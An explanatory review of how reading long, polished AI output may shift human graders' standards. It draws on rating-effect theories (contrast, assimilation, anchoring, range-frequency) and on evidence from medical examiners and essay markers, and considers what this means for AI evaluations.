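# How seeing AI output changes the way people grade human work

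## What it means for a grader's standard to shift

A grader's standard is how good they think a piece of written work must be to earn a given mark. Researchers who study examinations have suspected for decades that this standard shifts depending on what the grader has just read. Graders now often read human work alongside the output of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, which tends to be long, orderly and detailed. If standards do shift, reading LLM output could change the marks graders give to shorter human work.

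Suppose a research team pays a hydrologist to grade answers to a question about why a well near the coast has turned salty and what its owner should do. A colleague of hers writes half a page, correctly explaining that heavy summer pumping has drawn seawater inland. He advises the owner to pump less, test the water every month and drill further from the shore if the salt persists. She gives his answer 8 out of 10. She then reads four answers from an LLM, each three pages long, with headings, a table of salt limits for drinking and irrigation, a monitoring timetable and a paragraph on other possible sources of the salt. When she grades her colleague's answer again, she gives it a 6.

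The claim to be tested is that reading model answers generally causes graders to give an unchanged answer a lower score the second time. The hydrologist is invented, and one pair of scores like hers would prove little, since graders often give the same text different marks on different days. A test also needs other graders who reread the half page after reading something else. Nobody appears to have published a randomised experiment with exactly this sequence, AI output first and human work second, so much of the relevant evidence comes from related settings such as medical examinations and essay marking.

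### How people grade open-ended work

Unlike a multiple-choice test, a legal memo or research plan has no answer key, so someone who knows the field has to judge it. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) call expert human graders the gold standard for such tasks, though expensive and slow.

Graders often give absolute ratings, meaning a score for one piece of work on a fixed scale. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a randomised trial in which participants wrote essays, used a typical setup. Each grader scored five essays from 0 to 10 on five dimensions of a rubric (a written list of criteria), then gave each essay an overall mark on the same scale. Beforehand, the graders read two example essays with suggested scores and the reasons for them. Most essays had three or four graders, and graders were more likely to earn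 a bonus if their scores were close to the others'. That incentive rewards agreement but does not necessarily keep standards stable, because graders whose standards all shift together will still agree.

The main alternative is the pairwise comparison, in which the grader picks the better of two pieces of work for the same task. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) notes that graders often agree more on such choices than on absolute scores, because choosing is simpler than placing a text on a scale. OpenAI based a large evaluation, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), on this method. Experts from 44 occupations read a work request with its reference files and ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables, such as slide decks or spreadsheets. A comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts wrote out their reasons. A professional in the same occupation had produced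 one of the deliverables, which served as the human baseline, the level of human performance against which an AI system is compared.

A shift in standard affects these methods differently. If the hydrologist starts to demand more of every answer, her absolute scores fall, but her choice between two answers stays the same. If she instead starts to care more about thoroughness and less about brevity, her choices can change too. A pairwise comparison also puts the AI answer beside the human one, so the grader has the long AI answer in view when judging the short human one.

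Most careful studies add blinding, which means hiding from graders who or what produced the work. Graders can still see the length, layout and level of detail, which are the features that would shift their standard. Readers of a published score therefore need to know who graded the work and how. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, asks developers to state how many people graded, how they were recruited and whether they had training for the task, and to describe the rubric and instructions.

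### The vocabulary of rating effects

In *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings*, Zhao, Andersson and colleagues (2017) describe an ideal in which raters absorb a stable set of standards and then apply it consistently to every essay. They call this ideal over-simplified. There are several terms for departures from it.

Severity is how low a grader scores compared with other graders of the same work. A hydrologist who gives 6 all day where her colleagues give 8 is severe, but her standard has not shifted. Examiners call severe graders hawks and lenient ones doves. Drift is a change in severity over a session or a longer period, whatever the cause. The hydrologist has drifted if, by five in the afternoon, she gives 7 to answers she would have given 8 at nine in the morning.

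A contrast effect pushes a score away from the quality of the work that came before. Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, describe it in medical examiners as unduly low scores after a good candidate and unduly high ones after a poor candidate. The drop from 8 to 6 would be an example, and so would a rise to 9 after several muddled answers. An assimilation effect pulls the score towards what came before. Having just given four 9s, the hydrologist gives the half page a 9 too. The same reading order could therefore lower the human score or raise it, and the claim about AI output assumes that contrast is the stronger effect.

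Anchoring is the pull of a later judgement towards a number or example seen first. If a screen shows the hydrologist a suggested mark of 5, she may give 6 instead of 8. This could happen in current practice, for example in *sudo L7* (2026), a test of AI coding agents in which software engineers labelled attempts at programming tasks to check automated graders. When the model graders were unanimous, the engineers saw their verdict before confirming or overturning it. The term is used in different ways. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations* treats anchoring as a relative of the contrast effect, but its example is a candidate who gets too high a grade after following a good one. That is a pull towards the earlier work, which is the sense used here.

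Priming changes which qualities come to a grader's mind. After reading four monitoring timetables, the hydrologist notices that the half-page answer has none, which had not bothered her an hour earlier. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) similarly suggests that the criteria people wrote down changed after they read model output because the concrete texts may have made some criteria feel more relevant than others.

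These terms overlap in practice. Drift is a change in a grader's standard over time, and contrast is one possible cause. If the AI-written answers happen to cluster in the afternoon, a contrast effect will look like examiner fatigue.

### Four reasons a human answer can score lower

In a study that also includes three-page model answers, the hydrologist might give the half-page answer a low mark because their standard has shifted. They would now expect three pages of detail for an 8, so the same half-page text would fall short. Formal models of how earlier examples change a rating differ on how this shift would work.

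She might also have always preferred long answers. A stable preference would have lowered the score at the first reading as much as at the second, so it alone cannot explain a fall from 8 to 6. But most studies collect only one score per grader for each piece, and a single score cannot distinguish a lasting preference for length from a recent shift in standard. Evaluators already treat length as a separate influence on scores. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement lists a "length-adjusted" score on a health benchmark.

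A grader's guess about who wrote an answer can also change the grade. By the fourth model answer, the hydrologist recognizes the machine's prose and concludes that a person wrote the half page. She may mark it down if she thinks machines know more, or mark it up out of loyalty to her profession. Blinding only partly prevents this. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but didn't change the style, and they concede that experts may have inferred the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Anthropic's Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

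The last possibility is that she learned something from the model answers. One of them mentions that road salt can contaminate a well just as seawater does, and that the ratio of chloride to bromide in a water sample helps to tell the two apart. She had forgotten this. An owner who drills further inland without that test may waste a lot of money, so an answer that omits the test is worse than she had thought, and her 8 was too high.

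### When a lower score is a correction

In that last version, the hydrologist's new standard is better than her old one, so it would be odd to call the change a bias. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls the general phenomenon criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they also discover their criteria by grading. The drift takes two forms. Sometimes a grader adds a criterion after seeing a kind of failure she had not thought of. The chloride test is an example, and it matters to the well's owner no matter who brought it up. At other times a grader reinterprets an existing criterion to fit what the model tends to produce. The paper describes users who had required a model to extract only proper nouns but, after seeing its lists, were ready to accept lists in which most entries were proper nouns. This second form is harder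 to defend because the change comes from the model's typical output, while the task has stayed the same. A hydrologist who comes to expect three pages because the last four answers had three pages has also let the model's output change her standard, though she has made it stricter.

This defence is weaker for medical examiners. Yeates and colleagues accept that experts can differ meaningfully in what they value, but argue that such differences do not easily explain contrast effects and drift. An examiner seldom learns any medicine from the previous student, whereas a specialist may well learn something about her field from a strong model's output. Applying findings from examinations to AI output therefore requires some care.

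Even when a grader has good reason to change their standard, comparing grades from before and after the change can be misleading. Research on patients' reports of their own health offers a close parallel. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a patient who rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. The patient then suffers the pain of a kidney stone, and afterwards rates the same back pain at 3. Both ratings are reasonable, and the 3 arguably rests on better knowledge of what a 10 feels like, but it would be wrong to subtract one from the other and report an improvement, because the back pain hasn't changed. This is recalibration, a change in the person's internal scale. Researchers distinguish it from reprioritization, where some components come to matter more than others, and from reconceptualization,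 where the person redefines the thing being judged. A grader could undergo any of the three. They might require more for an 8, start to value completeness over brevity, or take a "good answer" to mean a consultant's report when it used to mean sound advice.

*Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods* (Sprangers, Sawatzky and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea from self-reports to subjective judgements of other people and of objects, such as works of art. The paper holds that such shifts may be meaningful, and that they threaten the conclusions drawn from the scores if analysts ignore them. For graders, this suggests asking separately whether the new standard has a reason that belongs to the task and whether the grader applied it to everything. Teachers who change a rubric halfway through a pile of scripts can go back and regrade the earlier ones. If the hydrologist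 does the same, including for the model answers, her scores become comparable again. If she does not, an answer she read on Monday and an equally good one she read on Tuesday get different marks, however good her reasons for the new standard.

Some methods for training AI change the grading standard as they go. *RARE* (2026) describes one in which models do the grading. When every output for a question earns full marks on a criterion, the method replaces that criterion with one that still separates better outputs from worse. This change is visible in the rubric, whereas a human grader may change her standard just as much without leaving a record.

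### What rests on these scores

Claims that AI matches human experts depend most directly on graders' standards. Patwardhan and colleagues write that the best models are approaching industry experts in quality, based on how often expert graders judged a model's deliverable at least as good as a professional's. If seeing polished machine output makes graders mark plainer human work lower, part of any such result reflects the shift in their standards. Automated graders would have the same problem, because developers train them on expert judgements or validate them against those judgements.

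Uplift trials compare people who have AI help with people who do not. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that decisions about releasing and governing advanced models increasingly draw on these trials. Participants will almost certainly notice that they are using a chatbot, so researchers sometimes blind the people who assess the results instead. But suppose unaided answers deserve a 6 on average and AI-assisted ones a 7, and the assessors read the assisted ones first. A contrast effect that takes one point off the unaided answers would double the measured uplift from 1 to 2. An assimilation effect would shrink it, which can be more dangerous in studies of misuse because an understated uplift makes a risky model look safe. Seven of the sixteen studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners looked at whether models could help with worst-case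 misuse. Shuffling the answers would spread a general rise in severity over both groups, but it would not help if the assessors had come to value length itself.

Developers also use human judgements to train models. They collect preference data, which records which outputs people marked as better, and adjust a model to produce more of what people preferred. If raters who are used to long answers mark short ones down, the next model will probably write longer answers, and its output will set the standard for later raters. We don't know whether this loop has a noticeable effect, and it depends on whether graders' standards shift at all.

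## Theories of how earlier examples change a rating

Psychologists studied how standards shift, using lifted weights, lemonade and photographs of faces, long before anyone graded machine-written text. Five of their theories are relevant to the hydrologist's case. In all five, she judges the half-page answer partly by comparing it with other things in her mind. The theories differ in what those things are and how she uses them, and under some of them her score can rise after she has read strong work.

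### The average and the range

The American psychologist Harry Helson developed adaptation-level theory, the oldest of these theories, in the 1940s and set it out at length in a 1964 book. He proposed that people judge things against a neutral point, the adaptation level, which is a weighted average of what they are judging, what surrounds it and what they have met before. Anything above this point seems heavy, bright or good, and anything below it seems light, dim or poor. The theory therefore predicts a contrast effect, in which strong examples raise the average and make the same answer seem worse.

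Suppose the hydrologist has read five human answers whose underlying quality is 2, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Their plain average is 4.8, and the answer of quality 6 is well above it. She then reads three AI answers of quality 9, 9.5 and 10. The average of all eight is about 6.6, so the same answer is now below average.

Allen Parducci, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought two other facts mattered more than the average: how far apart the best and worst items are, and how many items fall below the one being judged. Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, combines them in the formula of range-frequency theory:

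J = wR + (1 − w)F

R is the item's place in the range, which is its distance above the worst item divided by the distance between the worst and best items. F is its rank, which is the number of items below it divided by the number of other items. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much R counts relative to F. J also runs from 0 to 1, and the grader converts it to whatever scale she has to use.

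Take w = 0.5. Among the five human answers, the one of quality 6 has R = (6 − 2)/(7 − 2) = 0.8. It beats three of the four others, so F = 0.75 and J = 0.775. On a scale from 1 to 7 that is 1 + 6 × 0.775 = 5.65. Once the three model answers arrive, the best item is a 10, so R = (6 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.5. The answer still beats three others, but there are now seven of them, so F = 0.429. J falls to 0.464 and the rating to 3.79. The same sum for every human answer gives this:

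| Quality of the human answer | Rating among human answers only | Rating with three model answers added | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 2.95 | 2.18 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 4.30 | 2.98 | 1.32 |
| 6 | 5.65 | 3.79 | 1.86 |
| 7 | 7.00 | 4.59 | 2.41 |

If the theory is right, seeing AI output would lower the ratings of the best human answers most, while the worst answer would keep its rating because it was already at the bottom. The average human score would fall and human scores would move closer together, so a very good specialist would look more like a mediocre one. A single AI answer would cause much of this effect. Adding one answer of quality 10 lowers the rating of the quality-6 answer to 4.30.

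Helson's and Parducci's theories usually predict that ratings will shift in the same direction, but their predictions can differ. If we add an answer of quality 0 and one of quality 9.6 to the original five, the average stays at 4.8, so the simplest version of Helson's theory predicts no change. Under Parducci's formula, the rating of the quality-6 answer drops from 5.65 to 4.88.

Parducci tested the formula with small winnings. Participants turned over cards and rated from 1 to 7 how satisfying each payout was. One group won between 1 and 21 cents, mostly near the top of that range, and the other won between 7 and 27 cents, mostly near the bottom. Both groups averaged 14 cents a card, yet the mean rating was 4.5 in the first group and 3.4 in the second. The formula had predicted 4.5 and 3.5. Parducci then calculated what would happen if the experimenter replaced half of the first group's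 21-cent wins with 30-cent wins. The participants would win more, but their mean rating should fall to 4.0, because every smaller win would look worse beside the new maximum.

Parducci also gathers ten comparisons from published experiments on money, the size of squares, the sweetness of drinks and similar things. In all ten, participants rated an item near the middle of the range lower when high items were more common, by 0.11 to 0.42 of the scale's length. That is good evidence for contrast, at least where the items differ along one obvious dimension and the experimenter controls everything the participant compares them with. But answers about a salty well vary in accuracy, completeness and clarity at once, and the grader remembers years of other people's answers.

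### Anchors and what they bring to mind

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, described an effect in the opposite direction. In their best-known demonstration, participants got an arbitrary number from a spinning wheel. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent among people whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45 percent among those whose wheel stopped at 65. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to people starting from the number and adjusting too little. This mechanism produces only assimilation, in which a rating moves toward the earlier one. If the hydrologist has just written down a 9, she starts her next rating from 9 and comes down too little.

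Strack and Mussweiler pointed out a gap in the adjustment theory in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997). People have a reason to adjust only if the starting number seems wrong to them. Yet in an earlier study, suggested prices from $65,900 to $83,900, all believable, influenced estimates for a house listed at $74,900. A rating of 9 for the next answer is believable too. More recently, *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reported no evidence that people adjust in one direction from an anchor.

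Strack and Mussweiler proposed that comparing something with a number changes what people remember about it. Someone asked whether the Mississippi is longer than 3,000 miles may picture the United States from north to south, whereas someone asked about 200 miles need only think of Louisiana. Those thoughts are still fresh when the person then estimates the river's length. To test this, Strack and Mussweiler had 32 students compare a landmark's dimension, such as the height of the Brandenburg Gate, with a high or low number, called an anchor. The students then estimated either the same dimension or another one, such as the gate's width. Estimates after high and low anchors differed by 1.75 standard deviations when the dimension was the same, but by only 0.24 when it changed. If the number alone had caused the effect, changing the dimension should have made no difference. In a second study,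 estimates moved away from the anchor when the two questions were about sufficiently different objects.

Mussweiler (2003) turned this into a general theory, the selective accessibility model, in *Comparison processes in social judgment*. A judge first glances at a few obvious features and forms a hunch that the two things are alike or unlike, then looks for facts that fit the hunch. Looking for similarities produces assimilation, and looking for differences produces contrast. In the hydrologist's case, the half page and the model answers both recommend less pumping. If she notices that first, she may find other shared strengths and mark generously. If she first notices the difference in length, half a page against three, she will look for what is missing.

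Haar (2004), in *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Sequential Judgments*, applied the model to exam grading. Participants played a teacher who graded two students in turn, after a seemingly unrelated task had led them to look for either similarities or differences. The similarity task made assimilation more likely and the difference task made contrast more likely. Across three experiments, assimilation was stronger than contrast, as Mussweiler's theory implies, because people tend to compare things that already resemble each other. Haar acknowledges that the theory can easily explain a result afterwards but has trouble predicting one, because almost any conspicuous feature can set the initial hunch.

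### Part of the picture, or the thing to compare it with

The inclusion/exclusion model describes how people use an example once it has come to mind. In *Constructing reality and its alternatives*, Schwarz and Bless (1991) assume that a judge needs a mental picture of the thing she is rating and another of the standard to compare it with. The rating moves towards an example that becomes part of the first picture and away from one that becomes part of the standard.

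Schwarz and Bless tested this with Richard von Weizsäcker, the widely respected president of West Germany. He had long belonged to the Christian Democrats, but his office kept him out of party politics. Participants who were first asked which party he belonged to rated Christian Democratic politicians at 6.5 out of 11. Those asked nothing about him gave 5.2, and those asked which office he held gave 3.4. Ratings of the rival Social Democrats stayed between 6.2 and 6.3. If thinking of von Weizsäcker had raised the standard for politicians generally, the Social Democrats' ratings should have fallen too, so the researchers concluded that participants asked about his office had left him out of their picture of his own party.

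*Mental Construal Processes* (Schwarz and Bless, 2007) reviews another of their experiments, which shows a change of standard more clearly. Participants who thought about a politician caught up in a scandal trusted politicians in general less but trusted each particular politician more. People include the scandal in their picture of politicians as a group, but use it as a low standard when they judge another individual. A model's answer and a colleague's answer are separate individuals in the same sense, so the theory predicts contrast when the hydrologist marks her colleague's half page, and assimilation if someone asks her how good the answers in the pile are overall.

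The theory also predicts that a more extreme standard of comparison has a larger effect. People trusted individual politicians more after thinking of one scandal-ridden figure than after thinking of that figure along with several moderately trustworthy ones, because the mixture made a less extreme standard. By the same reasoning, four AI answers scattered among twenty ordinary human ones should shift a grader less than four AI answers alone.

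### Worse work or different numbers

If the hydrologist's rating falls from 8 to 6, the half page may now seem worse to her. She may also have recalibrated, as the patient did with back pain, so that the half page seems just as good as before but she now keeps the top of the scale for the three-page answers. She would still send the half page to the well's owner if only her use of the scale has changed, but she may hold it back if the answer seems worse.

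Anchoring researchers have the same dispute. In 2012 Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed that an anchor changes how large the numbers on a scale seem, but not what people believe about the object. They called this scale distortion, and *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring* lists it as the latest of five candidate explanations. The experiment in *Anchoring without scale distortion* put twelve questions about other values on the same scale between the anchor and the estimate. If scale distortion caused anchoring, these questions should have distorted the scale again and removed the anchor's effect. But the original anchor still influenced the estimate, and the number participants had considered just before estimating had little effect.

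Ratings alone seldom show whether graders have changed their standard or re-anchored the response scale. Schwarz and Bless say the two are hard to tell apart in practice, and they do not try. A response that does not use the scale would separate them. Researchers could have some graders read model answers and others read ordinary human ones, then ask everyone to mark the same half page and decide whether the owner should act on it or pay for a second opinion. If the graders who read model answers give lower marks but make the same decisions as the others, they have only changed how they use the numbers. If more of them also want the second opinion, the work does seem worse to them. Researchers could also ask for a fee or a probability, but those are numerical scales too, and graders might re-anchor them in the same way.

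Studies of colour have found that people move the point at which they call something blue when blue items become rarer or more common. This may only be a change in how they use the word, so *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* describes a task in which people judged how similar colours were without naming any category. Their similarity judgements also changed when 90 percent of the colours came from one category, which means that, at least for colours, context affects more than the choice of label.

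### The replication record of priming

Some of these theories rely on priming research, parts of which have failed to replicate. In 1996, John Bargh and colleagues reported that students walked more slowly after unscrambling sentences containing words associated with old age. A Belgian team repeated the study in 2012 with infrared timing and found no slowing, except when the experimenters expected it. A 1979 experiment was closer to rating. It found that people who had unscrambled hostile sentences judged a man whose behavior was ambiguous to be more hostile. When more than twenty laboratories repeated it in 2018, the effect was close to zero. Schwarz and Bless had cited the 1979 result as evidence for assimilation.

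This is a problem for the claim that stray concepts affect how people read ambiguous work. It also calls for some caution about Haar's experiments, which used an unrelated task to set the participants' focus. But the evidence for contrast in ratings does not depend on such hidden influences. Parducci's participants attended to every item and rated them all on one scale, and a grader who reads four AI answers and then a human one does much the same. A 2014 project that repeated thirteen findings in 36 groups of participants found strong anchoring effects, but essentially no effect in two priming studies, one with a flag and one with images of money. Studies of medical examiners also find contrast without any priming task.

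### What the theories predict for AI output

In Mussweiler's theory, whether a rating moves toward an earlier example (assimilation) or away from it (contrast) depends mainly on how similar the two items seem, and small cues can change that impression. *Sequential Effects in Judgements of Attractiveness* cites an experiment in which judges scored gymnasts in sequence. The scores moved together when the judges believed the gymnasts came from the same country, and apart when they believed the countries differed. AI output that looks like human work, such as half a page of plain paragraphs, could therefore raise the mark of the human answer that follows. The same content spread over three pages with tables would be more likely to lower it.

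The theories disagree about how extreme examples affect ratings. In Parducci's formula, better model answers always lower the scores of human answers, because they stretch the range. Schwarz and Bless likewise cite work in which moderate examples produced assimilation and extreme ones produced contrast. In *Beauty Beyond Compare*, however, Cogan, Parker and Zellner (2013) found that moderately attractive faces made the less attractive faces that followed seem worse, but extremely attractive faces did not. Contrast returned when the researchers told participants to think of all the faces as one category. Their explanation is that people do not compare things that are too different, and an older experiment with lifted weights had shown the same pattern. *Attractiveness difference magnitude affected by context, range, and categorization* likewise reports that a large enough gap removed every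 effect of context on how different two faces seemed. Perhaps slightly better examples raise a rating, much better ones lower it, and extremely better ones have no effect. Nobody knows which of these effects a strong model's answer to a question about wells would have.

This disagreement matters most when graders know which answers come from a machine. A label separates the answers into two categories, which encourages contrast according to Schwarz and Bless. In one experiment they review, first-year students recalled a good or bad event from the past two years and then rated their current lives. Students who recalled a good event gave higher ratings than those who recalled a bad one, but this reversed when the instructions added that those years were "before you came to the university". On that evidence, labelling the answers as AI output should make human answers look worse. If Cogan and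 colleagues are right, the label should prevent this, since the hydrologist would treat the machine's answers as a separate category and stop comparing human answers with them. An experiment could test the two predictions by giving graders identical answers and labelling them for only some graders. It would have to allow for the fact that people sometimes correct their ratings when they notice an irrelevant influence, and Schwarz and Bless point out that such corrections can themselves move ratings towards the earlier examples or away from them.

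What the grader does with the AI output also matters. Haar describes a study of ratings of a secretary's work in which contrast appeared when participants rated the earlier performance, and assimilation when they only read about it. In another study, watching a good earlier performance produced contrast, while reading a favourable report of it produced assimilation. A hydrologist who marks four answers from an AI model might therefore grade human work more harshly, whereas one who hears only that the model scored 9 might grade it more generously. Both effects can occur in the same session. *Sequential biases on subjective judgments* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2018) found assimilation and contrast together in ratings of faces and ringtones. When participants were told the value of the previous item, contrast disappeared but assimilation only weakened.

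Side-by-side grading could affect ratings differently. Wedell, Parducci and Geiselman (1987), in *A formal analysis of ratings of physical attractiveness*, found contrast when people saw faces one after another and assimilation when they saw them in pairs. A human answer might therefore be rated higher beside a polished model answer. But people take in two faces at a glance, while a grader has to read two reports in turn, so the finding may not apply to grading.

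A longer gap between items should weaken the influence of earlier ones, at least if that influence depends on what is fresh in memory. The psychologist Robin Kramer writes in PsyPost's *Our psychological biases mean order matters when we judge items in sequence* (2017) that the influence may shrink or vanish with more time. But the anchoring effects that lasted through twelve intervening questions suggest that a short break may not be enough.

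Parducci's formula has no term for time, so it leaves open whether the chatbot answers a grader read last week still belong to her context. If they do, habitual users of AI would respond very differently to an experiment than people new to its output. Suppose three answers of quality 9, 9.5 and 10 are already in the hydrologist's context. Three more like them leave the range unchanged and affect only the rank, so her rating of the human answer of quality 6 drops from 3.79 to 3.40. A researcher would record a fall of 0.39 points, compared with 1.86 for a grader who had never read such output. The researcher might conclude that AI answers barely affect the hydrologist's standard, when most of the shift had happened before the experiment.

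## Examiners who see strong work first, in experiments and in live examinations

According to theories of comparison, strong work could either lower or raise the next score, so only studies of people who mark can settle which happens. Most of these studies concern doctors who watch trainees or teachers who read essays. In experiments, markers usually give average work a lower score after strong work. Records of real examinations are less consistent: some show the same pattern, a well-designed test at an English medical school found no effect, and a very large set of Chinese essay marks showed the opposite.

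### Doctors who watched good trainees

Senior doctors in Britain often watch a trainee with a patient and rate the performance, in an exercise called the Mini-CEX (mini clinical evaluation exercise). In 2011 a team of medical educators used it in an online experiment with 41 physicians from England and Wales who had experience of it. The team randomly assigned 20 to score three good performances by first-year trainees, and the other 21 to score three poor ones. All 41 then scored the same three borderline performances from 1 (well below expectations) to 6 (well above), where 3 meant borderline.

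Physicians who had seen good trainees gave the borderline videos 2.7 on average, and those who had seen poor trainees gave them 3.4, a difference of 0.67 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.28 to 1.07). After seeing good trainees, physicians gave a failing score in 33 of 60 assessments (55 percent) and a passing score in 5. After seeing poor trainees, they gave a failing score in 15 of 63 (24 percent) and a passing score in 25. Physicians with more years of practice scored no differently. In a later review of this work, Yeates and colleagues attributed 24 percent of the variation in scores to the earlier videos and 18 percent to some physicians always being harsher than others. Kevin Eva, one of the researchers, concluded in a University of British Columbia statement that people probably judge any performance relative to others, whether it is clinical work, an essay or figure skating.

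Yeates, O'Neill and colleagues (2013), in *'You're certainly relatively competent'*, tested whether doctors have any insight into this effect. Consultants who watched a set of videos from best to worst gave an average score of 2.97, while those who watched the same set from worst to best gave 3.50. They also rated their confidence in each score, and these ratings were unrelated to the effect. Researchers therefore can't identify the affected scores by asking graders how sure they are.

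The team also asked each consultant what percentage of other doctors at the same stage would do better than the one in the video. The contrast in scores remained, even though thinking about typical trainees might have steadied them, and the percentages showed the same effect. The best-to-worst group estimated that 57 percent of other trainees would do better, and the worst-to-best group estimated 43 percent. This suggests that the groups weren't just using the scoring scale differently, because a consultant who is only saving the top scores for better work has no reason to change her estimate of how many real trainees would do better. However, a percentage is a numerical scale too, so the groups may also have used it differently.

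Written comments avoid this problem. In *Relatively speaking* (2015), 61 clinicians gave scores and wrote feedback, and a second set of judges analysed the feedback without knowing the order of the videos. The tone of the comments shifted in the same way as the scores, but their content did not. If seeing good trainees had brought new criteria to mind, the clinicians should have commented on different things, as the hydrologist does when she starts to notice that a monitoring timetable is missing. They seem to have noticed much the same things and judged them more harshly.

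### A group that saw nothing first

An experiment that compares markers who saw good work with markers who saw poor work can't show which group's scores shifted. Perhaps 2.7 is the normal score for those borderline videos, and seeing poor trainees first raised the other group's average to 3.4. The claim about AI output concerns only the effect of seeing strong work, so testing it requires a third group that saw neither.

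Kravitz and Balzer (1992), in *Context effects in performance appraisal*, had 123 undergraduates rate a taped lecture of average quality after two good lectures, two poor ones, or none. The usual comparison, between ratings after good lectures and ratings after poor ones, misleadingly suggested a contrast effect. Better designs showed contrast only after poor lectures, while good lectures raised the average lecture's rating. This is weak evidence for assimilation because they also found problems with how they had set up the good lectures, but they recommended that researchers stop using the usual design. Bravo and Kravitz (1996), in *Context effects in performance appraisals*, had 207 students rate instructors from written scripts and compared them with a group that read scripts of random quality. They found contrast in the ratings of an average instructor, and poor instructors had more influence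 than good ones.

The 61 clinicians, who were expert markers, gave a borderline performance 3.55 when they saw it first and 2.96 after a good one, a fall of 0.7 standard deviations. They gave a good performance 4.36 when they saw it first and 5.01 after a poor one, a rise of 1.3 standard deviations. Weak work again had the larger effect relative to the spread of scores, but a single video of strong work was enough to lower the next score. The fall of 0.59 points on the scale from 1 to 6 is equivalent to about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, somewhat less than the hydrologist's drop from 8 to 6.

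### Essay markers

Educational researchers had found the same pattern in essay marking decades earlier. Meadows and Billington (2005), in *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability*, describe an experiment by Hales and Tokar (1975) in which student teachers gave two average essays significantly lower marks after reading five good essays than after reading five poor ones. Daly and Dickson-Markman (1982) objected that this design had no adequate control. They added one group that marked the test essay alone and another that marked it after essays of mixed quality, and the mark still depended on the quality of the earlier essays. Meadows and Billington report the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is hard to say whether essay marking is more or less prone to contrast than the marking of clinical performances.

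The markers in many of these experiments were students with little training. Spear (1996, 1997) used practising teachers and real science reports, reasoning that factual work should be easier to mark objectively, but still found a contrast effect. Two earlier pieces of work shifted the marks more than one did, and Spear doubted that reading a few scripts before starting to mark would prevent the effect. In a study by Vaughan (1991), raters recorded their thoughts aloud as they marked. They often called an essay better or worse than the one before, and tended to merge the essays into one long text in their minds.

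Hughes, Keeling and Tuck tried for several years to remove the effect. In 1980 they compared markers who gave a single overall mark with markers who followed strict guidelines on how much weight to give to style, originality, grammar and so on. The two groups were equally susceptible. In 1983 they warned two groups of markers about the effect and had one of them also sort the essays roughly by quality before rereading and grading them. Both groups' marks shifted about as much as those of markers who knew nothing about the effect. Hughes and Keeling tried model essays in 1984, also without success.

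In some of their results, scores for average essays shifted more than scores for good or poor ones. This partly agrees with the consultants' results, where the order of the videos affected scores for good and borderline trainees. It is less clear whether the effect wears off. Meadows and Billington report that it tended to disappear after markers had graded a number of essays, because their standards had settled by then. But they also report that a block of good or poor essays late in the pile had as much influence as one near the start.

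### What the records of real examinations show

Candidates in real examinations aren't ordered by quality. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), students move through a circuit of short stations, each with an examiner who scores them. If they arrive in no particular order, a student's score should be unrelated to the scores of the students just before. In *Are Examiners’ Judgments in OSCE-Style Assessments Influenced by Contrast Effects?*, Yeates, Moreau and Eva (2015) looked for such a relationship in 5,288 scores from a British clinical assessment and from admission interviews at the University of Alberta's medical school.

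Scores tended to be lower when recent candidates had done well. The average score of the previous three candidates predicted a candidate's score better than any single earlier score did, and explained up to 11 percent of the variation. The relationship persisted late in the examination, where it was strongest with the candidates four to six places ahead. Yeates, Moreau and Eva think that examiners accumulate past cases and compare new candidates with them, and that the early cases may matter most.

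In 2022 Yeates and colleagues published a cleaner test, using a third-year examination at Keele University in England. Examiners had scored videos of students on a tablet between live candidates. Some saw a given video early in their session and others late. By chance, some saw it after stronger students and others after weaker ones. The data were 157 scores from 38 examiners, on a scale from 6 to 27.

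The videos averaged 19.5 after stronger students and 18.9 after weaker ones. This small difference is in the direction of assimilation and could easily be due to chance. The test statistic implies a 95 percent interval from about 0.8 points of contrast to about 2 points of assimilation. In the experiments with doctors, contrast was typically 0.6 standard deviations, which would be about 2.2 points on Keele's scale. The study therefore makes a contrast effect of that size unlikely in this examination.

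The same videos averaged 19.9 when they appeared in the first eight places of an examiner's session and 18.6 when they appeared later, a fall of 0.35 standard deviations. Since the recordings were identical, the examiners' marking must have changed. Nearly a quarter of all station scores were close enough to a pass mark for a change of that size to alter the result. However, the scores as a whole, most of them for live students, showed no significant trend, and Yeates and colleagues call the finding somewhat tentative.

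In a Chinese examination, by contrast, raters gave higher marks when more of their recent scores had been high, an effect called assimilation. In 2011, 67,500 school leavers in one province wrote a short English essay about a series of pictures as part of the university entrance examination. Zhao and colleagues analysed the marks that 88 raters gave these essays over five days. A computer distributed the essays at random, and at least two raters scored each one out of 20. Zhao and colleagues counted how many of a rater's previous nine scores had been 16 or more, and allowed for each student's results elsewhere in the English test. Raters who had just given nine high scores gave the next essay 1.79 points more than raters who had given none, but nine in a row was very rare. Raters with four recent high scores gave about 0.59 points more than raters with one, or 13 percent of a standard deviation.

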